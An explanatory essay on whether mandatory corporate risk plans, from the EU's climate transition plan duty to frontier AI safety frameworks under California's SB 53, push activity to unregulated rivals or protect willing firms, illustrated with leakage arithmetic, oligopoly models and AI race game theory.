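# Do mandatory corporate plans push activity elsewhere or protect willing firms? Leakage and level-playing-field arguments, from climate plans to frontier AI

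## What a mandatory corporate plan is and how the two arguments run

Governments sometimes require companies to write plans for reducing a harm they cause. A manufacturer might have to plan how to cut its greenhouse gas emissions, and a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models might have to plan how to keep them from helping someone build a weapon. No such law reaches every company in the world, so legislators have to consider who gains if only firms in their jurisdiction must plan. Opponents say rivals elsewhere gain by taking over the business, and go on causing the harm. Supporters say the law helps firms that wanted to be careful but could not afford to be while their competitors were careless.

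### The duty to plan

A plan duty is a legal duty on a company to adopt, and usually to carry out, a written plan for reducing a specified harm. A detailed example is Article 22 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the consolidated text of a law that the EU adopted in June 2024. Most of that law concerns "due diligence", which means finding and dealing with human rights abuses and environmental damage in a company's operations and supply chain. Article 22 separately required large companies to "adopt and put into effect" a climate transition plan that aimed, through best efforts, at a business model compatible with limiting global warming to 1.5 °C and with the EU's goal of climate neutrality by 2050.

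The article also specified what a plan had to contain. The company had to set targets for 2030 and for every fifth year up to 2050, based on "conclusive scientific evidence". Where appropriate, these had to include absolute cuts in emissions from its own operations, the energy it bought, and its wider supply chain and products. It had to describe the measures it would take to meet the targets, such as new technologies or changes to its products, quantify the investment behind them, and explain the role of its board. It had to update the plan every twelve months and describe its progress.

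The company had to carry out its plan, but it did not have to hit the targets. In the preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the final text before signature, the lawmakers described the duty as an obligation "of means and not of results" and accepted that a company might miss a target that was no longer reasonable. A company that had already published a transition plan under the EU's separate reporting rules had met its duty to adopt one, but it still had to carry the plan out. In February 2026, before any company had to comply with Article 22, the European Union deleted it through Directive (EU) 2026/470 on the ground that it was disproportionate.

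The counterpart for AI is the safety framework, a developer's written plan for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers of the most capable models to "write, implement, comply with" and publish such a framework. The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on what the European Commission describes as a small number of providers of the most advanced models. These providers can show compliance by following a code of practice or by other suitable means. The code's first commitment, as given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, is to adopt a "state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework".

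Plan duties let the company decide much of the plan's content. Under the California law, for instance, the developer defines the thresholds at which it treats a model's abilities as potentially catastrophic. The leakage argument and the level-playing-field argument both assume that the duty changes what companies do. If companies can satisfy it with paperwork, the duty burdens them little, so none will move to avoid it, and it will not restrain a careless rival.

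### Leakage and the leakage rate

Leakage is the increase a rule causes in the regulated activity or harm outside the rule's reach. The leakage rate is that increase divided by the reduction inside the rule's reach. The concept comes from climate policy. In its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, expressed the rate as the rise in carbon dioxide emissions outside the countries that act divided by the fall in emissions inside them.

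Suppose a rule cuts emissions by 100 units inside its reach and 14 units appear outside because of it. The leakage rate is 14/100, or 14%, and the world is 86 units better off. Other values follow from the same arithmetic:

| Change inside | Change outside caused by the rule | Leakage rate | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | −5 | −5% | −105 |
| −100 | 0 | 0% | −100 |
| −100 | +14 | 14% | −86 |
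| −100 | +100 | 100% | 0 |
| −100 | +120 | 120% | +20 |

A rate of zero means that nothing moved on balance, though opposite effects may have cancelled out. A negative rate means that harm also fell outside the rule's reach. This can happen when firms under the rule develop cleaner methods and others copy them; the IPCC noted that such a "spillover of learning" may alter the technology that unregulated regions choose. A rate above 100% means that the rule increases total harm. Between zero and 100%, the rule still reduces total harm, but by less than the figures from inside its reach suggest. A legislator may decide that a rule with a 60% leakage rate is too expensive for what it achieves, but that does not mean the rule makes matters worse.

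Under this definition, emissions outside count as leakage only if the rule itself causes them. If emissions outside rise by 30 units after the law takes effect, and 16 of those would have come anyway because demand there was growing, only the other 14 are leakage. *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse*, a brief from the American research institute Resources for the Future, points out that production and investment shift for many reasons, some of them unrelated to policy. A factory that opens abroad the year after a new law is therefore weak evidence of leakage by itself. A rule can also cause leakage while emissions outside are falling, if they would otherwise have fallen further.

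The leakage rate also depends on what one counts. Suppose a rule removes 100 tonnes of steel production, and foreign mills that pollute twice as much per tonne make 50 tonnes more. Only 50% of the activity has leaked, but 100% of the pollution has. Choosing a unit is even harder for AI, which has no equivalent of the tonne. One can count models released or research staff who moved, but safety frameworks mostly address the risk of rare and very large events. The California law defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. If one developer outside the rules could cause such an incident, a low leakage rate in models or staff would be much less reassuring than a low rate in tonnes of carbon.

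### Three escapes

Activity can escape a rule by moving to another jurisdiction, shifting to an exempt firm, or leaving the regulated market.

Most people think of the escape as relocation. A company moves a plant abroad, or keeps the plant and loses orders to a foreign competitor whose costs have not risen. Lawmakers can limit this with a market-access rule, which applies to anyone selling into a market, wherever the seller is based. Article 22 was partly such a rule. It covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in worldwide turnover, and foreign companies with more than €450 million in turnover inside the EU. EU lawmakers treated turnover as a proxy for a company's effects on the European market, and held that these effects justified applying EU law to foreign companies. A company that moved its head office outside the EU would still have been covered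 if its turnover inside the EU stayed above €450 million.

The two tests did not match, however, so whether a company and its closest rival faced the same duty could depend on where each was registered. A manufacturer with 5,000 employees and €1 billion in sales, €100 million of it in Europe, would have needed a plan as an EU company but not as a foreign one. The mismatch could also favour EU companies. A foreign trading house with 300 staff and €500 million of European sales would have needed a plan, while an EU company with the same staff and sales would not, because the employee test applied only to EU companies. Lawmakers limited the test in this way because the EU's legal concept of an employee does not transfer easily to other countries.

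The second escape is for activity to move to exempt firms, which can happen without crossing a border. An exempt firm is a competitor that the duty does not cover because of its size, ownership, location or type of product, and it may be in the same city as the firms that are covered. California's framework duty applies only to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that had, together with their affiliates, revenues above $500 million in the previous year. In the findings at the head of the law, as AGORA reproduces them, the legislators wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledged that models from such companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

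Thresholds also change. When the European Union amended its due diligence directive in 2026, it raised the thresholds for the remaining duties to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, partly because the largest companies have the most resources and the most influence over their suppliers. An EU company with 3,000 employees, which the 2024 text could have covered, is now exempt from duties that its bigger competitors still have.

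A company can also withdraw from the regulated market by ending sales there, or never launching a product there, while carrying on elsewhere. Market-access rules make relocation less useful and withdrawal more attractive. For example, a foreign company could have avoided Article 22 by keeping its European sales below €450 million. Withdrawal still protects the people the legislator represents if the harm is local, as with an unsafe appliance, but it protects them much less if the harm crosses borders. Greenhouse gases warm the climate wherever a company emits them, and a criminal can use an AI model against people in a country where the developer never offered it.

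### The level-playing-field argument

The level-playing-field argument is that a duty binding all competitors lets a willing firm act carefully without falling behind. It assumes that firms face racing pressure, the incentive to cut precautions because a rival may otherwise get ahead.

Suppose two firms each earn 100. A precaution costs 10, and a firm that takes it alone also loses business worth 20 to the other. Each firm's owners value being careful at 15. If neither firm takes the precaution, each ends with 100. A firm that takes it alone ends with 100 − 10 − 20 + 15 = 85, so neither wants to go first. If both take it, neither loses business to the other and each ends with 100 − 10 + 15 = 105, which both prefer to 100. But if they only promised each other to take it, either could break the promise, gain the other's lost business and end with 120. A duty that binds both firms protects them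 in the sense that it keeps each at 105.

The argument works only if the firms are willing. If the owners in the example valued care at 5 instead of 15, the duty would leave each of them with 95, worse off than before. The duty might still be a good law, because the public is safer, but nobody could defend it as helping the firms. The duty also has to bind the rival in practice, not just on paper, and cover the precaution that loses a firm business. A rule that both firms must publish a plan does little for the careful one if the other can publish a weak plan and carry on as before.

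Lawmakers often use "level playing field" more loosely. In 2024 the European Union justified its directive partly by the "need for a level playing field for companies", but its concern was that several member states had passed their own laws and companies faced a patchwork of rules. In 2026 it gave the same reason for a uniform ceiling on fines. Uniform rules for companies that are already regulated may well be useful, but that is different from protecting a careful firm against a careless one. California's legislators came closer to arguing for such protection. They found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily but that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently, and they concluded that reporting had to be mandatory. Yet their stated purpose was to inform the government and the public, and they made no finding that the more open developers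 had lost business. The claim that binding rules shield careful firms therefore needs separate evidence.

### How both can be true

In the two-firm example, if the duty covers only one firm, that firm ends up with 85 and its rival with 120, and business worth 20 moves to the rival, which takes no precaution. This is the leakage argument. It uses the same numbers as the case for a common duty and differs only in which firms the duty covers.

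Real markets usually lie between these cases. If the law binds two firms but cannot reach a third, each bound firm is protected from the other but exposed to the third. When few customers see the third firm's product as a substitute, the protection is large and the leakage small. When customers switch easily, the two bound firms compete on equal terms with each other, but both lose business to the third. Between these extremes, the duty both protects willing firms and pushes some activity elsewhere. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on facts about the particular industry: which companies compete, how easily customers or projects move between them, and which of them the duty covers.

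Leakage concerns the total amount of harm, whereas the level-playing-field argument concerns whether a firm can be careful without losing business to less careful rivals. A duty with a leakage rate of 14% may still protect a willing firm from most of its rivals. But a duty may protect nobody, even without leakage, if no firm was avoiding precautions for fear of competitors.

Several kinds of evidence address these questions. Theory can show when activity would move or racing pressure would ease, but not how often those conditions hold. A laboratory experiment can isolate the effect of a common rule on people's choices, but in a setting far simpler than an industry. Forecast studies simulate a policy's effects, so their results depend on the model's assumptions. Outcome studies measure what happened after a policy took effect, and have to separate the rule's effects from those of other changes.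 Laws, company policies and public statements record what people promised or threatened, which may differ from what they later did. Because Article 22 never bound a company, nobody can measure its leakage, and the measured evidence has to come from other rules.

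## Economic theory: when a one-sided duty moves activity elsewhere

Economists often study leakage in industries with only a few large firms, where a change in one firm's costs noticeably affects its rivals. In the usual model, which goes back to the French mathematician Augustin Cournot, the price falls as total sales rise, and each firm chooses to sell the amount that earns it the most given what the others sell. Two firms are enough to show when a duty on one moves business to the other, and why this depends on the kind of cost the duty imposes.

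### A cost on every unit

Suppose the price is 100 minus the total sales of firms A and B, and each unit costs 10 to make. If B sells 30, A earns the most by also selling 30, and vice versa. The price is then 40, so each firm earns a profit of 30 on each of its 30 units, or 900 in total.

Now a law obliges A alone to take precautions that cost it 6 per unit. If B kept selling 30, A would cut its sales to 27, because each unit has become less profitable. The cut raises the price, so B sells more, and in this model it replaces half of every unit A gives up. A then cuts a little further and B adds a little more, until A sells 26 and B sells 32. A sells 4 fewer units than before and B sells 2 more, so the leakage rate is 50%. If the law binds both firms, each sells 28 and nothing leaks, because no firm in the market is exempt.

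Firm A earns 676 when the duty covers it alone and 784 when the duty covers both firms. A firm that cannot escape a duty therefore gains if its rival has to bear it too, even if the first firm's owners don't value being careful.

Ritz (2009), in *Carbon leakage under incomplete environmental regulation*, derived a general formula for markets of this kind. The leakage rate for sales is the number of exempt firms divided by one more than that number. If the law covers only one firm in an industry of N, the rate is (N−1)/N, or 80% with five firms. If it covers four of the five, the rate drops to 50%, because only one exempt firm remains to pick up the lost sales.

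These rates depend on how the firms compete. If they sell identical products at the same cost and undercut each other's prices, two exempt firms are enough to take the whole market, and Ritz puts the rate at 100%. The rate is lower when customers do not see the products as close substitutes. If each unit a firm sells lowers its rival's price by only half as much as its own, the rate in the two-firm example falls from 50% to 25%.

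The leakage rate for emissions can be lower than the rate for sales if the duty makes A's production cleaner. Suppose each unit initially causes one tonne of emissions, and the 6 per unit that A spends reduces this to 0.8 tonnes. A's emissions fall from 30 tonnes to 20.8, while B's rise from 30 to 32. The leakage rate for emissions is 2/9.2, or about 22%, while the rate for sales is still 50%. A plan duty is meant to make production cleaner or safer, so a study that only counted lost sales could overstate how much harm had leaked.

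The effect on pollution also depends on which firms the law exempts. *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage* (Fowlie, 2007) showed that a partial rule can increase total pollution if the exempt firms are much dirtier than the regulated ones. If they are cleaner, a partial rule can reduce pollution by more than a rule that covers every firm. Suppose A emits 3 tonnes per unit, B emits 1, and neither can lower that rate. Without a duty they emit 120 tonnes. A duty on A alone cuts the total to 110, but a duty on both cuts it only to 112, because some business returns to A. By the same logic, exempting a small AI developer is less worrying if its models are less dangerous than those of the firms it takes customers from.

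### A fixed cost

Writing a plan costs roughly the same however much a company sells. Suppose A has to pay a lump sum of 200 instead of 6 per unit. The lump sum doesn't change the profit from selling one more unit, so A still sells 30. A's owners are 200 poorer, but no business leaks to B.

If the lump sum is more than 900, A would lose money by staying, so it leaves the market. B, now alone, expands from 30 units to 45. A gives up 30 units and B adds 15, so the leakage rate is again 50%, but the whole shift happens at once.

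| Duty | A sells | B sells | Price | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 | 40 | 900 | 900 |
| 6 per unit, A only | 26 | 32 | 42 | 676 | 1,024 |
| 6 per unit, both firms | 28 | 28 | 44 | 784 | 784 |
| Lump sum of 200, A only | 30 | 30 | 40 | 700 | 900 |
| Lump sum of 1,000, A only | 0 | 45 | 55 | 0 | 2,025 |

A might also relocate. *The case for carbon leakage and border adjustments* (Cameron and Baudry, 2023), a survey of the research, describes a model by Markusen and colleagues in which many firms may relocate at once if the burden of a new rule exceeds the fixed cost of moving. In the two-firm example, A could earn 900 again by moving beyond the law's reach, so it would pay up to 224 to move under the duty of 6 per unit and up to 200 under the lump sum of 200. If it moved, all 30 of its units would be outside the law, a leakage rate of 100%. A modest duty may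 therefore cause no leakage for years and then a lot if the duty grows or moving becomes cheaper. For the same reason, a finding that firms stayed put under a light rule is weak evidence of what they would do under a heavy one.

A duty to write a plan and a duty to carry out costly measures should therefore cause leakage differently. The cost of writing a plan is mostly fixed, so it should move little business unless it is large enough to make a firm leave. Measures that raise the cost of each unit should move some business even when they are cheap. Article 22, the EU's climate plan duty, would have imposed both kinds of cost, since companies would have had to put their plans into effect.

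Drafting a safety framework and testing a model before release are mainly fixed costs for an AI developer, which do not depend on how many people use the model. Checking each conversation for signs of misuse and turning away paying customers cost more as use grows. The leakage argument is therefore stronger against a framework that requires these checks and refusals than against one that requires only documents and tests.

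Fixed costs weigh more heavily on small firms. A fixed cost of 200 is tolerable for a company that earns 900 but would drive out one that earns 150. This is a reason to exempt small companies, but exempting them creates the unregulated rivals that the leakage argument depends on.

### Market-access rules and withdrawal

Under a market-access rule, A saves nothing by moving its factory abroad, and B bears the same cost even if it has always been based abroad. The outcome changes from 26 and 32 to 28 each.

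A can still avoid the duty by giving up its sales in the market. If the duty costs 6 per unit, A stays, because it still earns 784 there. But if each firm has to pay a lump sum of 1,000, each would lose 100 by sharing the market, whereas one firm alone would earn 1,025. So one of them leaves, even though the law treats them equally. A company that earns little in the regulated market will leave sooner than one that earns a lot there, however large its profits elsewhere.

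A company that wants to stay in the EU must then choose between selling a separate version of its product there and selling the EU-compliant version everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) set out this choice as a decision tree in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. Suppose a software company earns 100 in the EU and 300 elsewhere, and complying in the EU would cost it 10. Maintaining two versions would cost another 20, while selling the EU version everywhere would reduce its profits elsewhere by 15. The company would earn 300 if it left the EU, 370 with two versions and 375 with one, so it would sell the EU version everywhere. If a second version cost only 5 to maintain, the company would earn 385 with two versions, and customers outside the EU would get the unregulated one. If the second version still cost 20 but complying in the EU cost 90, the company would leave.

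### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the EU can set rules for companies around the world without the cooperation of other governments. The effect is called "de facto" when companies apply EU rules everywhere because it suits them, and "de jure" when foreign governments adopt similar rules. Both counteract leakage. If a company's product causes 10 fewer units of harm in the EU because of a rule, and 30 fewer elsewhere because the company sells the same version there, the leakage rate is −300%.

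Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, gave five conditions for this to happen:

- The market is large enough that companies cannot easily replace the sales they would lose by leaving.
- The government has the expertise to write detailed rules and the power to punish companies that break them.
- It prefers stricter rules than other governments do, since a company that meets the strictest standard usually meets the laxer ones as well.
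- The rules apply to something that cannot easily move. Consumers mostly stay where they are, while capital can go to another country.
- Companies find it impossible or unprofitable to follow different standards in different places, which Bradford calls non-divisibility.

In her examples, the spread of EU rules depends heavily on the industry. Dow Chemical announced that all its production would meet the EU's chemicals regulation, wherever it sold the products. Korean and Japanese carmakers with many European customers responded to the EU's rules on recyclable parts and toxic metals, but American carmakers, who sold virtually no cars in the EU, hardly did. Labour standards do not spread in this way, because a company can easily give its European staff longer holidays than its staff elsewhere.

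Bradford also describes why exporters may want a level playing field. An exporter that has paid to meet EU standards competes at home against firms that have not, so it often has a reason to lobby its own government for the same rules. Firm A similarly earns more when B bears the duty too, but it would earn even more if the duty were repealed, so it might lobby for that instead.

AI meets some of these conditions better than others. European customers cannot easily move, but training runs, researchers and investment can, so a duty that depends on sales in Europe is harder to escape than one that depends on where a company trains its models. Divisibility varies by precaution. If a developer trains a single model for worldwide use, safety testing done for Europe also covers the model everyone else uses, but the developer can easily limit a warning label or a blocked feature to European users.

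Siegmann and Anderljung made a similar distinction in their study of the draft AI Act. They thought companies were more likely to extend a requirement worldwide if it added little to the cost of each sale, or if meeting it separately for Europe meant splitting the product early in its development. They expected mere disclosure requirements to have a weaker effect, because a company can add a disclaimer for European users without changing the underlying system. They also reported the European Commission's estimate that the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring software, would add 6–10% to development costs, much of which companies would pay only once. Those uses are not the same as frontier models, but one-off costs like these make worldwide compliance cheaper.

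Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, is more doubtful that the AI Act will set a global standard. He argues that the risks of AI are much less certain than those the EU's data protection law addressed, and that a few giant companies may not dominate the AI market as they do most of the internet economy. He expects governments to borrow from one another instead of following the EU.

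The EU's preference for strict rules may also be weakening. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a law delaying the AI Act's high-risk rules, which, as Perugini notes in *Europe's regulatory double bind*, had been due to apply from 2 August. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". The delay did not affect safety frameworks, but companies have less reason to redesign a product for the whole world if they expect the EU to relax its rules.

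### When better practice spreads

Cameron and Baudry call the spread of cleaner methods to unregulated firms the innovation channel. They contrast it with two channels that increase emissions elsewhere: competition, as in the two-firm model, and energy prices. When a region that limits emissions buys less fossil fuel, the world price falls and other regions burn more. Similarly, if a rule led some AI developers to train fewer models and buy fewer computing chips, chips could become cheaper for everyone else.

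The business scholar Michael Porter went further in 1991, arguing that well-designed environmental rules can lead companies to find improvements they had overlooked, and that the savings can cover some or all of the cost of complying. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis. In its strong form, the regulated firm becomes more competitive. Suppose the duty leads A to adopt a process that emits 0.8 tonnes per unit instead of 1 and lowers its unit cost from 10 to 7. A then sells 32 units and B sells 29. A's emissions fall by 4.4 tonnes and B's by 1, a leakage rate of about −23%. If B copies the process, each firm sells 31 units and emits 5.2 tonnes less than before the duty, and the leakage rate is −100%.

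One objection is that A would have wanted a cheaper process anyway, so it is unclear why it needed a law to find one. Defenders of the hypothesis reply that managers have limited time and information, and that a legal duty makes them look for savings they had missed. That is plausible for some firms, but it is a weak basis for assuming that a duty will generally pay for itself. Some studies of the EU's carbon market found that regulated firms became more competitive. Cameron and Baudry suggest that productive innovation may explain this, but so may firms' ability to pass costs on to customers.

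Better practice can spread even if the hypothesis is wrong. A regulated firm may spend a great deal on developing a precaution that others can then copy cheaply. For example, an AI developer that works out and publishes a reliable test for dangerous abilities saves an exempt developer the research. The exempt developer still has to pay to run the test, and has to give up sales or delay a release if its model fails. Publication removes only the research cost, so it should do more to spread precautions that are cheap to adopt than those that are expensive to adopt.

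### What would leak in AI

The two-firm model measures sales, but an AI rule could displace training, releases, revenue or risk, and these need not move together. A developer could train its models in another country and still apply the same safeguards, which would move training without moving risk. It could release a model everywhere except Europe, and Europeans would lose access but still face the danger from the model. Customers could switch to an exempt developer that is just as careful, which would move revenue and leave total risk roughly unchanged.

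Whether a cost is fixed or per-unit depends on what one counts as a unit. Testing a model before release is a fixed cost if the unit is a customer, but a per-unit cost if the unit is a model. A testing duty might therefore lead a developer to release fewer models without changing how many people use its models.

Also, moving sales reduces risk only if the risk depends on sales. The chance that someone uses a model for fraud probably rises with the number of users, so a fall from 30 to 26 would reduce it. But criminals could steal a dangerous model as soon as it has been trained, however few customers the developer has. That risk depends on how many companies train such models and how well they protect them.

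Leakage can also offset a cut in accident risk, much as it offsets a cut in carbon emissions, although probabilities do not add up exactly as tonnes do. Suppose two developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophic accident in a given year. The chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.98 × 0.98, or 3.96%. A duty then lowers the first developer's chance to 1%, but the second takes over some of its business, raising its own chance to 2.5%. The combined chance is now 1 − 0.99 × 0.975, or about 3.48%. Without leakage it would have been 2.98%. The duty still reduces the overall risk, but leakage has cancelled about half of the benefit.

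The comparison with tonnes becomes less accurate as the risks grow. Suppose two developers each have an independent 40% chance of an accident, so the chance of at least one accident is 64%. If a duty lowers the first developer's chance to 20% but the second's rises to 55%, the overall chance is still 64%. A 15-point rise has offset a 20-point fall, so a leakage rate of 75% is enough to cancel the duty's benefit, whereas with tonnes it would take 100%.

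The calculation also assumes that the accidents are independent, which is a poor assumption for deliberate misuse. A criminal group that can choose between two models will use the one with the weaker safeguards. Suppose there is a 2% chance that such a group exists and could get past either developer's safeguards. The combined chance is then also 2%. If the first developer's figure falls to 1% and the second's stays at 2%, the group uses the second model and the total does not change. If the second's figure rises to 2.5%, so does the total. Leakage is only 50% in that case, but the duty has made misuse more likely.

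## Race models and a laboratory experiment: when a common rule eases competitive pressure

In the two-firm sales model, the law sets how careful each firm is and the firms choose how much to sell. In race models, firms choose their own precautions, so these models can show when fear of a rival makes firms less careful, and whether a duty would ease that fear or make it worse.

### The careful/fast game

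Suppose two AI developers each choose to be careful or fast. If both are careful, each earns 3. If both are fast, neither gets ahead and both run a higher risk of a costly accident, so each earns 2. If only one is fast, it earns 4 and the careful one earns 1.

Each developer does better by being fast, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 against a careful rival, and 2 instead of 1 against a fast one. Both therefore end up with 2, although both would get 3 if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

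Now suppose a law fines any fast developer 1.5. A fast developer then earns 2.5 against a careful rival and 0.5 against a fast one, so care is the better choice in both cases. Both are careful, so each earns 3 and neither pays the fine. Any penalty above 1 has the same effect.

If the law binds only one developer, that developer is still careful, because being fast would earn it 0.5 instead of 1. But its exempt rival is fast and earns 4. The bound developer would have earned 2 in an open race.

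### When firms need assurance

The incentives change if a developer that is fast alone earns 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because an accident at one company would ruin the whole industry. Each developer now prefers to be careful if its rival is careful, since 3 is more than 2.5. It still prefers to be fast if its rival is fast, since 2 is more than 1. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It has two stable outcomes, one where both developers are careful and one where both are fast.

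The outcome depends on what each developer expects the other to do. With these payoffs, a developer should be careful only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful too. A fine of 0.5 would lower that threshold to one third. A trustworthy inspection of the rival might work without a fine.

A duty on one firm also works differently in this game. The bound firm is careful, and an exempt rival that can see this chooses to be careful too, so both earn 3. The one-sided duty therefore protects the bound firm, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it leaves that firm with 1. But the exempt rival has to believe that the bound firm is careful, and it will not believe this if the bound firm can meet its duty with paperwork.

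Much therefore depends on whether an AI developer would still want to race if it knew that its rivals were not racing.

### Early models

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early formal model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The advantage of finishing first leads them to skimp on precautions. More teams, greater hostility between them, and better information about one another's capabilities can each make disaster more likely. Each team chooses only once, so none can slow down when a rival does.

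In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues modeled a population of developers who choose between safe and unsafe development and copy strategies that do well. When developers can win quickly, those who ignore safety tend to win, which harms society. But regulation does not always help in the model, because developers' private incentives conflict with the public good only under some combinations of risk and timing. In some long races, society benefits from more risk-taking.

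### Stopping when a rival might not

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that observe and react to each other. Each firm improves its technology until it decides to stop, after which it cannot restart. A firm's profits rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rival's does. Pushing the most advanced technology further also risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

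Each firm compares how fast further progress would raise its profits with how fast it would raise the risk of disaster. If profits grow faster, the firm continues regardless of what its rival does. If the risk grows faster, the firm wants to stop provided that its rival stops too, as in the assurance game. When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes beyond the point where the risk starts to outweigh the gain. When they find out too slowly, both may race forever.

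The economists then let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop. In one illustration, with payoffs measured in multiples of current profit, stopping together is worth 10, racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping alone beside a rival that never stops is worth 0.74. Suppose a firm takes two units of time, on average, to learn that its rival has stopped. By their formulas, if each firm thinks the chance that its rival would ever stop is below about 9%, the only stable outcome is a race that ends in disaster. Above about 17%, a firm does better by stopping first and hoping that the other follows. Between those figures, the firms may either stop together or race forever.

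These thresholds are low because the illustration assumes a very dangerous technology, so stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. If the technology were less dangerous, firms would need more trust. Faster news can also backfire when trust is moderate, because each firm may prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped before it stops too.

The rival that never stops resembles a competitor beyond the law's reach. If only the other firm has a duty to stop, that firm's payoff falls by more than a third, and the rival still carries on towards disaster. But an exempt competitor is not necessarily reckless. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to build AI far more capable than humans, and that the United States should avoid provoking such a race.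 In the assurance game, a false belief that the other side will race is enough to start a race.

### Slowing down to match safety research

In a second model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed whenever they like, so a firm can slow down without stopping for good. Safety research advances steadily in the background, and disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research. Firms "pace" if they advance no faster than safety research.

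Whether racing or pacing is stable depends on how dangerous racing is. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the average danger of racing, expressed as a constant rate, is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing. Between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable. Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not.

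In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The danger is 0.9, which puts the firms in the middle range. If two level firms both pace, each earns 0.40 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.345 if both race, so both would prefer to pace together. But neither wants to pace alone, because a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races would earn 0.340 by slowing down until the rival caught up, and 0.345 by racing from the start.

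In the middle range, a common duty to pace could move the firms from racing to an outcome they both prefer. Below the lower cutoff, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so the duty would cost them money. It might protect the public but not willing firms. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is stable without a law.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a firm may not notice for some time that its rival has sped up. Suppose the danger in the example is a constant 0.9 whenever a firm is ahead of safety research. By the economists' formula, a firm that secretly races gets a payoff of 0.345 if its rival finds out at once, but almost 0.417 if the rival finds out very late. The payoff from pacing is 0.40, so a long enough delay makes cheating the better choice and turns an assurance problem into a prisoner's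 dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators could help by tracking models before release. A duty to disclose internal capabilities might therefore ease racing pressure even without limiting speed, provided that the important rivals had to disclose theirs too.

### More rivals, less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms spend a larger share on speed, and disaster is more likely if one of them succeeds.

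The economists also find a critical market size below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. In larger markets, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to reduce their own payoffs on balance, so a common limit would be most useful to firms in these markets. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that mergers, regulation of resources, devices that commit firms to restraint, and the entry of a cautious public developer can each help in some circumstances.

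If an exemption for small firms keeps more developers in the race, it may therefore increase the pressure on all of them, including those the duty covers.

### How much of the pressure comes from rivals

A developer might hurry because it wants to beat its rivals, because it is impatient for profits, or because others bear part of the danger. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure these motives in a scenario with three developers, set between the arrival of AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three, and arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize.

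| Arrangement | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Early arrival wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule is the single research share that would maximise the developers' combined payoff. That payoff leaves out customers and the rest of the public, so even this very slow pace is only what would suit the companies.

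Gan asks how much safety an extra month would have to buy before a developer accepted the delay. He measures safety by cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole period. If the cumulative hazard is H, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^−H. With N developers, a monthly discount rate r, a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's value, and a measure κ of how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning it, a racing developer requires a reduction of

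Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With three developers, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this comes to about 8.3% a month. Impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points. Another 0.50 points arise because each developer ignores the danger its speed creates for the other two. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize. Under a common rule, the developers would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25%.

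The contest looks dominant partly because of how Gan set up the model. He assumed that racing developers would spend half their computing power on research, then set κ high enough to produce that choice. The 7.5 points are therefore the amount he needed to explain the assumed speed, not an industry measurement.

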